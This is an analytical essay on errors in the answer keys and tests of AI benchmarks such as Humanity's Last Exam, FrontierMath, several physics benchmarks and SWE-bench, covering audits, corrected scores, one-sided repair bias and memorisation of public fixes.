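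The prizes create a risk that ImageNet doesn't have. ImageNet's photographs existed before anyone screened them, whereas a contributor to the exam could write a question to defeat the models. A contributor might succeed by finding a hard problem, but also by getting the answer wrong or wording the question ambiguously, perhaps without noticing. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions come with a wrong answer, and that the models fail 95% of those but only 15% of the rest. Then 19% of all submitted questions are kept, and a quarter of those have a wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly careful group of contributors could produce a poor answer key.

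Human review could have caught the errors, but it was brief. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the organisers told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind each answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* likewise reports that experts spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

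In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The auditors also objected to trivia designed to trip models up, such as which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year.

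The exam's makers revised their paper in response and ran their own check, which found an error rate of 18%. An official answer can contradict a published paper and still be right, so some difference between the two figures is unsurprising. Even 18% is high for an answer key, and larger than most of the gaps between leading models.

Ríos attributes the errors to both the screen and the short reviews. That is plausible, but the audit can't separate the two causes because it covered only questions that the models had failed. To measure the effect of the screen, someone would also have to check the answers to questions that it rejected. If those had just as many errors, the cause would be how contributors wrote questions or how reviewers checked them.

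FutureHouse released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, containing only questions whose answers both its agent and human experts had confirmed. Requiring the agent's approval has the opposite effect to keeping questions that models failed, because it favours questions that a model with access to the literature can confirm. Similar models may therefore score higher on the set for reasons unrelated to the errors it removed.

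Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and its Qwen model team, made a broader correction in *HLE-Verified*. They combined expert review of all 2,500 questions with repeated attempts by several models. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, so they don't affect scores.

On text questions whose wording or answer the researchers had changed, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its score on all the text questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. This overall gain is about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which suggests that the changes affected roughly a quarter of the scored questions. All seven models in the published comparison gained about 8 to 12 points, and their order stayed the same except that the revision broke a tie.

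Experts looked at every question for the new key, so they could in principle find errors that the models shared with the original key. But the team that revised the key also develops Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the models it scored. That model gained 8.2 points, less than most of the others, so there is no sign in the scores that the revision favoured it.

### Applying the image results to text

The formula applies to any benchmark, because it only counts questions, but the values of c and f that Guo measured may not carry over. An ImageNet classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, and the 66 classifiers in the strictest screen were trained on the same kind of labels they were scored against. Both facts make it easier to reproduce a wrong label. If a chemist makes an arithmetic slip in an exact numerical answer, a model is unlikely to make the same slip, so a text screen may keep more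 than the 21% of faulty items that survived on ImageNet. But if the wrong answer is a common misconception, many models may give it, and the screen will then remove the question.

The correct answer is also harder to establish for expert questions. People can usually see whether a photograph shows a particular object, although ImageNet's two relabellings disagree on 14% of images. A chemistry question may require an expert to read several conflicting papers.

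Guo's evidence that comes closest to text is from VQA v2, a benchmark of written questions about images. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions and for 66% of those that six models all failed. One failed question asked what kind of traveller would appreciate an advertisement on a bus. The official answer was "london traveler", which three people had given, and a model that answered "Tourist" was counted as failing. The curve fitted on ImageNet predicted the share of disputed answers to within 1.6 points on average. These results show that screens collect ambiguous questions, but they don't show how many wrong official answers the screens collect, because a disputed answer is not necessarily wrong.

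Careful checking after the screen seems to make a large difference. AdVQA, another benchmark of questions about images, kept questions that had fooled a model, and Guo expected more disagreement among its annotators than in VQA v2. By a comparable measure, only 10.5% of AdVQA's questions were disputed, against 19.2% of VQA v2's. Two or three more people had also checked each AdVQA question, and it was kept only if at least two judged that it could be answered from the image. Guo suggests that this removed the ambiguous questions, but arrived at that explanation after seeing the result.

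*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a small text study, used model failures to look for errors in existing exams. It gave several language models statistics exams written for people and reviewed every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other failed questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question the model couldn't see. Nobody had chosen these exam questions to defeat models, and the review found no wrong keys in two of the exams. Failure by nearly every model was therefore a good reason to check the key, but it often had another cause.

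Guo is preparing a companion study of text answer keys. Until someone audits both the kept and the rejected questions of a text benchmark, the ImageNet curve can't provide an error rate for Humanity's Last Exam.

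## Answer keys corrected after models were scored

People notice many errors in an answer key only after the benchmark is in use, when strong models keep contradicting the key. In 2026, two large reviews corrected mathematics and physics benchmarks already used to compare the leading models. Scores rose after both, in some cases by more than 30 percentage points. How reliable the new scores are depends on who made the corrections and which questions they checked.

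### FrontierMath's early error estimates

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them for Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, such as a large whole number or a symbolic expression, and the writers aimed to keep the chance of guessing it below 1%. None of the six models tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems.

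Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for mistakes and ambiguity. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample, and these found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) later gave the original estimate as 7% and counted known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems.

The same post shows how a faulty key can look like a limit on what models can do. Over 127 runs, various models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. The researcher picked ten of the unsolved problems and ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on each another 100 times, but it solved none of them. He guessed that with further attempts the share of problems solved would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, he concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach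 for the models of the time.

However many times a model attempts a problem whose key is wrong, it won't be marked correct unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. The 2026 review found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the same share that no model had solved. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones may not be the same, and some of the unsolved ones were surely just hard. Still, the 10% allowance was far too small.

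Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two more faults turned up in Tier 4, the hardest part, while Epoch AI was testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grading of a problem, so staff re-marked old answers and found that five configurations of OpenAI's models had solved it. The other was in the wording of a problem, which staff corrected and reran only on models that had scored above 10% on the tier. They also fixed a public sample problem whose wording didn't match what its author meant. Several models had correctly answered that problem as written.

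### Version 2 of FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later it released version 2, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

| Part | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share with errors |
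|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Neither the notice nor the list of changes includes the names of the models that flagged problems or the number of flags that the human reviewers rejected. A third of 350 is about 117, and the final count was 147, so the review must have found about 30 faulty problems that had not been flagged by May, and more if the reviewers rejected any flags.

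The second reviews in 2024 had found errors in only about 5% of their sample. Epoch AI may have counted errors differently then, and it added the Tier 4 problems later. The difficulty of the problems is another likely reason for the low figure. Reading the author's solution takes much less effort than solving the problem from the start, but a reviewer who only reads it can easily accept the author's mistake.

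Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The effect is easier to see for systems with scores on both versions. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system of the same name, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (48%) on version 1. Epoch AI ran that test without letting the system's developers see the problems. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that draws partly on a secondary leaderboard, gives the system about 76% on version 2. It also reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The two systems kept their order, but the gap between them shrank from over 12 points to about 3.

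Digital Applied concludes that the old key had mostly been rejecting correct answers from GPT-5.5. This can't be the whole explanation if the article's figures are correct. GPT-5.5 solved about 17 of 48 private problems on version 1, and version 2 has 41. Even if it had failed all seven of the removed problems and then solved all twelve corrected ones for the first time, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%, slightly below the reported score. GPT-5.5 must also have done better on some unchanged problems, perhaps because a new run went well. And where Epoch AI corrected the wording, the model faced a new problem, so its old answer may not have been right.

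### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which could have compromised the answer key's independence from OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems, owns them and can see the solutions to all but 50 held back for testing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from naming its funder, and that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors.

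Epoch AI can compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with its results on the rest, to look for signs that OpenAI trained the model on those solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

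A model that had memorised the solutions would have scored close to 100% on the problems OpenAI held, so large-scale memorisation is unlikely. The rise in scores on version 2 is further evidence against it, since correcting the key would have lowered a memorising model's score. Neither observation rules out a small advantage.

### The physics audit

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, based mainly at Yale University, audited six physics benchmarks. UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench consist largely of exercises and competition-style problems. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory (the physics of materials such as magnets and superconductors), and CritPt has research-level challenges from many areas of physics.

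The auditors sorted apparent model errors into benchmark errors, grader errors and model errors. They counted a missing assumption as a benchmark error if a solver needed it and couldn't infer it from the question.

An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The official answer, −√2, was impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The auditor found a mistake in the last step and agreed with the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, 2 − √2.

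On one PHYBench problem, the grading program gave no credit for an answer equivalent to the reference. The problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, and GPT-5.6-Sol gave P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Ansari and colleagues describe an HLE-Physics question on which the model itself made the error. It had to add three symmetry factors, which it correctly found to be 48, 16 and 128, but it added their reciprocals instead.

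On four of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two.

| Benchmark | Questions | Marked right, not reviewed | Reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 104 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
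| PHYBench | 100 | 44 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 78 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 252 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The auditors blamed the model in only 12 of 250 cases, or about 5%. They labelled a case a benchmark error if the question was defective, even if the model had also made a mistake, so the model may have been wrong in more than 12 cases.

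Physics PhD students did these reviews, using the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and one student reviewed the other 54. The pairs agreed on 71% of their questions, and a third review settled the rest. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, but on 13 HLE-Physics questions one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model.

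The AI-written review could repeat a model's mistakes, because an AI system may find a mistaken derivation convincing for the same reasons that the model produced it. The students could overrule the review, but they had it when they made their judgments. To measure its influence, the team would have had to give some students the same questions without it.

### Scores before and after the audit

After the reviews, Ansari and colleagues retested the models on the corrected benchmarks. Scores are averages over four attempts, except for the CritPt scores from before the audit. Those are averages over five attempts and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

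| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
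| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |

Ansari and colleagues warn that the scores before and after correction come from different sets of questions. On HLE-Physics, this difference is large enough to account for the whole rise. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47.3% on 202 questions, the equivalent of about 96 correct answers. Its corrected score was 78.7% on 116 questions, the equivalent of about 91. Its total fell slightly, but the auditors had removed 86 questions on which it earned very few marks. The same is true of Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

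Removing a question with a wrong key is reasonable, because a mark lost on it doesn't measure the model's ability. But the corrected score depends heavily on the auditors' labels. If the third review had found the model at fault on all 13 disputed HLE-Physics questions, the benchmark would have kept up to 13 more questions. If GPT-5.6-Sol earned no marks on them, its score would be about 71% instead of 78.7%, which is still far above 47.3%.

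On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the rise in scores comes from better grading. The original grading programs rejected many correct answers because of how the model wrote them, so the corrected scores on these two benchmarks depend less on which questions the auditors removed.

### One-sided repair

Nobody reviewed the 252 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently answered correctly, so the repair of these four benchmarks was one-sided. If the key and the model had the same wrong answer to any of those questions, that answer was still scored as correct.

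In the version of the earlier 1,000-question example where the key and the model share half their errors, a reviewer now checks every model answer that was marked wrong and makes no mistakes.

| Group | Questions | Original mark | After one-sided repair | With a perfect key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and model both right | 850 | right | right | right |
| Key wrong, model right | 50 | wrong | right | right |
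| Key right, model wrong | 50 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Key and model share an error | 50 | right | right | wrong |
| Score | 1,000 | 90% | 95% | 90% |

The reviewer checks the 100 questions that the model was marked wrong on and correctly reports that the key was at fault in half of them. Correcting those answers improves the key and restores the 50 marks that the model had unfairly lost, but it leaves the 50 that the model had unfairly gained. The reviewer will also think that the key was wrong on 50 questions, when it was wrong on 100.

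As before, m is the share of questions on which the model is wrong, and s the share on which the key and the model have the same wrong answer. The model loses marks for its own errors except where the key shares them, so after a perfect one-sided repair its score is

1 − m + s

True accuracy is 1 − m, so the score is too high by s. One-sided repair is therefore harmless if there are no shared errors, and it cannot make the score too low if the reviewer labels every case correctly.

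Removing faulty questions instead of correcting them has nearly the same effect. If the reviewer drops the 50 faulty questions, the model scores 900 out of 950 (94.7%), although it answers only 850 of those 950 correctly (89.5%).

One-sided repair can also favour the model whose failures the reviewer checked. The second model from the earlier example has a true accuracy of 95% and makes its mistakes independently of the key. Before the repair, it scores 85.5%. The repair leaves 50 wrong entries in the key, all of which match the first model's answers. The second model's score therefore rises only to about 90%, while the first model, which makes twice as many mistakes, now scores 95%.

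The HLE-Physics scores are consistent with a small effect of this kind. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3 were within 0.3 points of each other. Afterwards they scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%, so the largest gain went to GPT-5.6-Sol, whose failures were used to select the questions for review. On PHYBench and UGPhysics, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from behind Gemini 3.1 Pro to ahead of it. The differences are small, so chance could explain some of them. Correcting the grading also helps most when a model's way of writing answers had caused grading errors.

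The size of the bias depends on how often models and keys share errors. A model is very unlikely to match a wrong 12-digit number in FrontierMath by accident, so the bias there is probably small unless the model has seen the solution. HLE-Physics includes multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers to choose from. Of the 116 questions it kept, 104 went unreviewed because GPT-5.6-Sol had already been credited with them. If GPT-5.6-Sol and the key shared an error on ten of those, the model's corrected score would be up to 9 points too high.

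An AI system that reviews every question may still miss errors in the answer key, because it may make some of the same errors itself. FrontierMath's AI-assisted review covered the whole benchmark, but its flags may be biased in this way.

### Reviewing questions the model got right

The auditors reviewed all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions, regardless of what the model had answered. Specialists outlined their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and removed one.

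A review restricted to questions with no answers marked correct would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions. GPT-5.6-Sol was marked correct at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50 questions, so at most 14 would have qualified for review.

These 16 questions aren't necessarily shared errors, because many of the faults were missing assumptions, and a model can guess the intended assumption and give the intended answer. The figure shows that benchmark faults are common among questions that models get right, but it doesn't show how many undeserved marks result.

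The repairs also required new judgments about what a question should ask. One CMT-Benchmark question lists four statements about a simple model of magnetism and asks which are correct. The original key had (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). The auditor decided that (b) was correct under an assumption the question hadn't stated, and that (c) was false as written but true of a closely related quantity. The auditor added the assumption, reworded (c) to refer to that quantity, and changed the key to (a), (b) and (c). The auditor could arguably have left (c) alone and changed the key to (a) and (b). Both repairs make the question and key consistent, but GPT-5.6-Sol's answer is correct only under the second.

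The auditors had to write their own key for CritPt because the official solutions aren't public. They chose 56 of the 70 challenges based on which specialists they could find, solved each one and compared the models' answers with their own. They found faults in the wording of 21 challenges, repaired 19 and removed two.

Even before these repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges when graded with the auditors' answer key, compared with the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had published for all 70. The choice of challenges explains little of this difference, because the model would have scored only 40% on the 56 even if every mark in the published score had come from them. The rest must come from the grading, differences between the official answers and the auditors', or how each group ran the model.

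Ansari and colleagues think most of the difference comes from the evaluation, because they had found similar grading errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without comparing the two sets of answers.

The auditors solved the challenges whether or not the model had been marked correct, so their key avoids one-sided repair. But it may not be independent of the models. Only one specialist reviewed each challenge, and the protocol let specialists use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. A specialist who accepted a flawed derivation from such a tool could introduce a model's error into the key.

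Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. This offers some reassurance, because both groups found that leading models solve most of the benchmark. However, they tested different models on different corrected versions, and Anthropic was scoring its own model, so a direct comparison of the two answer keys would be stronger support.

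### Whether the extra reviewing is worth the cost

An auditor could fairly reply that most of the flagged errors were real. The impossible star ratio and the rejected rope tension are errors regardless of what anyone thinks of the model, and fixing them improves the benchmark for later users. Reviewers will also find more faults per hour among questions that strong models fail, which matters because specialists' time is scarce. The physics team couldn't find enough experts to cover all of CritPt, and a single FrontierMath problem can take days to solve.

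This is a good defence of one-sided review for finding faults, but a weaker defence of using the results to say how accurate a model is, because any shared errors would be in the questions left out. OpenAI's 3% error estimate for SimpleQA has the same limitation.

The auditors could have estimated how often the key and the model shared an error by reviewing a random 50 of the 252 unreviewed questions, which would have increased the number of questions under review by a fifth. If careful reviewers found no shared errors among the 50, the rate among all the unreviewed questions would probably be below about 6%. If they found five, the team could have lowered the scores accordingly. The reviewers would need to solve the questions before seeing the key or the model's answer, because matching answers can easily persuade a reader that both are right.

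Without such a sample, the score on a benchmark corrected only on questions the model was marked wrong on should be read as an upper estimate. This bias favours the main conclusion of Ansari and colleagues, that leading models have nearly reached the top of these benchmarks. Their best evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where GPT-5.6-Sol scored about 87% after auditors had also examined questions it got right. The 78.7% score on HLE-Physics is lower and less certain.

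## Tests taken from software projects in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Specialists wrote FrontierMath's answer key to test models. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks released in 2023, uses tests that programmers had already written for their own software. Those programmers weren't writing with the scored models in mind, so the tests started out about as independent of the models as a specification can be. Several audits have since found that many of the tests reject correct solutions.

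### How a task is made

Most of the software in SWE-bench is developed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. A developer then proposes a change to the code, usually with new or updated tests. SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks made from such issues in 12 Python projects. The model works as an agent, which means it can read and edit files and run commands. It receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and produces its own change, called a patch.

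OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests used to grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they should show whether the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. A patch has to pass both groups, and the agent can't see the tests.

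The developers wrote each test to confirm their own fix and had no reason to make it accept a different one. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning in the exact words they had settled on while discussing the fix. An agent never sees that discussion, and it fails if it makes the setting work, which is a reasonable response to the issue.

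This test shows that a specification can be independent without matching the task the model was given. The wording of the warning has nothing to do with any model's mistakes, so the test is independent. It also suited scikit-learn, whose developers wanted that warning. It became the wrong specification only when SWE-bench paired it with the issue text alone.

### The screening in 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and suspected that the benchmark understated their ability. It hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

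The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible ones.

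OpenAI chose the tasks for review at random, but its next audit, in 2026, started with tasks a model had failed.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. It covers the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

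| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has a narrow test. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. The issue is a request for the diagrams to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The developers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent's patch draws the right diagram but gives the helper another name, the test file crashes on import and the patch fails before any test of the diagrams runs.

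One of the wide tests comes from sympy, a mathematics library whose developers fixed three issues in one change. The benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fix that issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of Verified. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that score.

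Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks in Verified, including the 362 that the audit left out. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and agents' results, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved and 5% of those that nearly all had solved, so checking the tasks that submissions fail is an efficient way to find overly strict tests.

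Reviewing rejected patches is a poor way to find weak tests, because a weak test lets a wrong patch pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a study of accepted patches, found that SWE-bench skipped test files the developers' fix hadn't changed, which inflated scores significantly. Aggarwal and Hu cite later work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that Verified had accepted from the top 30 submissions. Correcting only the overly strict tests would still let wrong patches pass.

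Aggarwal and Hu also tried to measure how much strict tests lowered scores. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged tasks, and the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests; 61% now passed. But loosening a fair test also lets more patches pass. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat those gains as upper bounds, since some patches probably passed only because the loosened test no longer checked something the issue required. They also acknowledge that Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that had flagged the tests.

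Running code can't determine which fixes should pass. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training set of similar tasks, and accepted a complaint that a test was too strict only after an actual alternative fix failed that test. Language models still had to judge whether the alternative fix was reasonable.

### Models that had seen the fixes

SWE-bench's issues, fixes and tests are public, so models may have been trained on them. To test this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. Given a task's number and part of its description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' change to the login code of Django, a framework for building websites. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the exact wording of a comment in another project's code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, produced details of both the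 description and the fix. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI had another model check for leaks. OpenAI published selected examples but no overall rate.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and judge whether its answers contained details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model they tested gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%.

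The 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer can often guess from the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but up to 53% for files from elsewhere. Memory is a better explanation for the 18%, although some fixes are a single line that many programmers would have written.

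Chen and colleagues disguised the code to see whether familiarity raises scores. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. The class `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The scores of the four models tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on Verified but held steady on tasks created after the models' release, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks harder. The models had apparently been relying on knowledge of the projects, though not necessarily of the fixes.

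Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes the benchmark invalid. Press (2026) points out that scores were close to zero at first, so models evidently hadn't memorised the answers. That is good evidence about the early models, but later models may have memorised more, and GPT-5.2 could reproduce at least one fix.

### Why narrow tests reward memory

Remembering the developers' fix helps a model on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve. It also helps on tasks the model could solve, but only if the test is too narrow to accept every correct fix, because the remembered fix then supplies the detail the issue left out.

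OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that had seemed almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1).

Suppose that two models each write a correct fix for 80 tasks out of 100, and that the tests for 20 of those 80 also require some unstated detail. One model has never seen the developers' fixes and guesses the detail correctly on two of the 20 tasks, so it scores 62. The other has memorized the fixes and gets the detail right every time, so it scores 80. Only the second score matches the number of correct fixes, but the 18-point gap between the models comes entirely from memorization. The tests are also no longer an independent check on the second model, because it repeats choices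 it has seen the developers make.

A pass on such a task doesn't prove that the model remembered the fix, because an agent might have guessed the missing detail or worked it out from the surrounding code. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for these details with and without access to the code, which would help to distinguish memory from inference.

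AI developers can also leave out tasks that a model seems to have memorized. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic did this when it reported headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer that does this decides which of its own model's successes count as memorization.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, made by Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the problems the benchmark was meant to address, starting with models seeing the evaluation code during training. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Each issue comes with written requirements and the names of any new functions, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint. OpenAI had also found fewer signs that models had memorized tasks in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

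OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation five months later, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In the first, AI agents examined each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

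The engineers formed their own view from the description, the tests and the developers' fix before they saw the AI analysis. That is a better safeguard than in the physics audit, where the students began with an AI-written review. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories the agent review assigned. But this agreement can't reveal faults among the other 445 tasks, because the filter had already set those aside.

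OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, which affect scores in different directions.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the instructions leave open | Too low |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests check requirements that a solver couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests don't check all of the requested feature | Too high |
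| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

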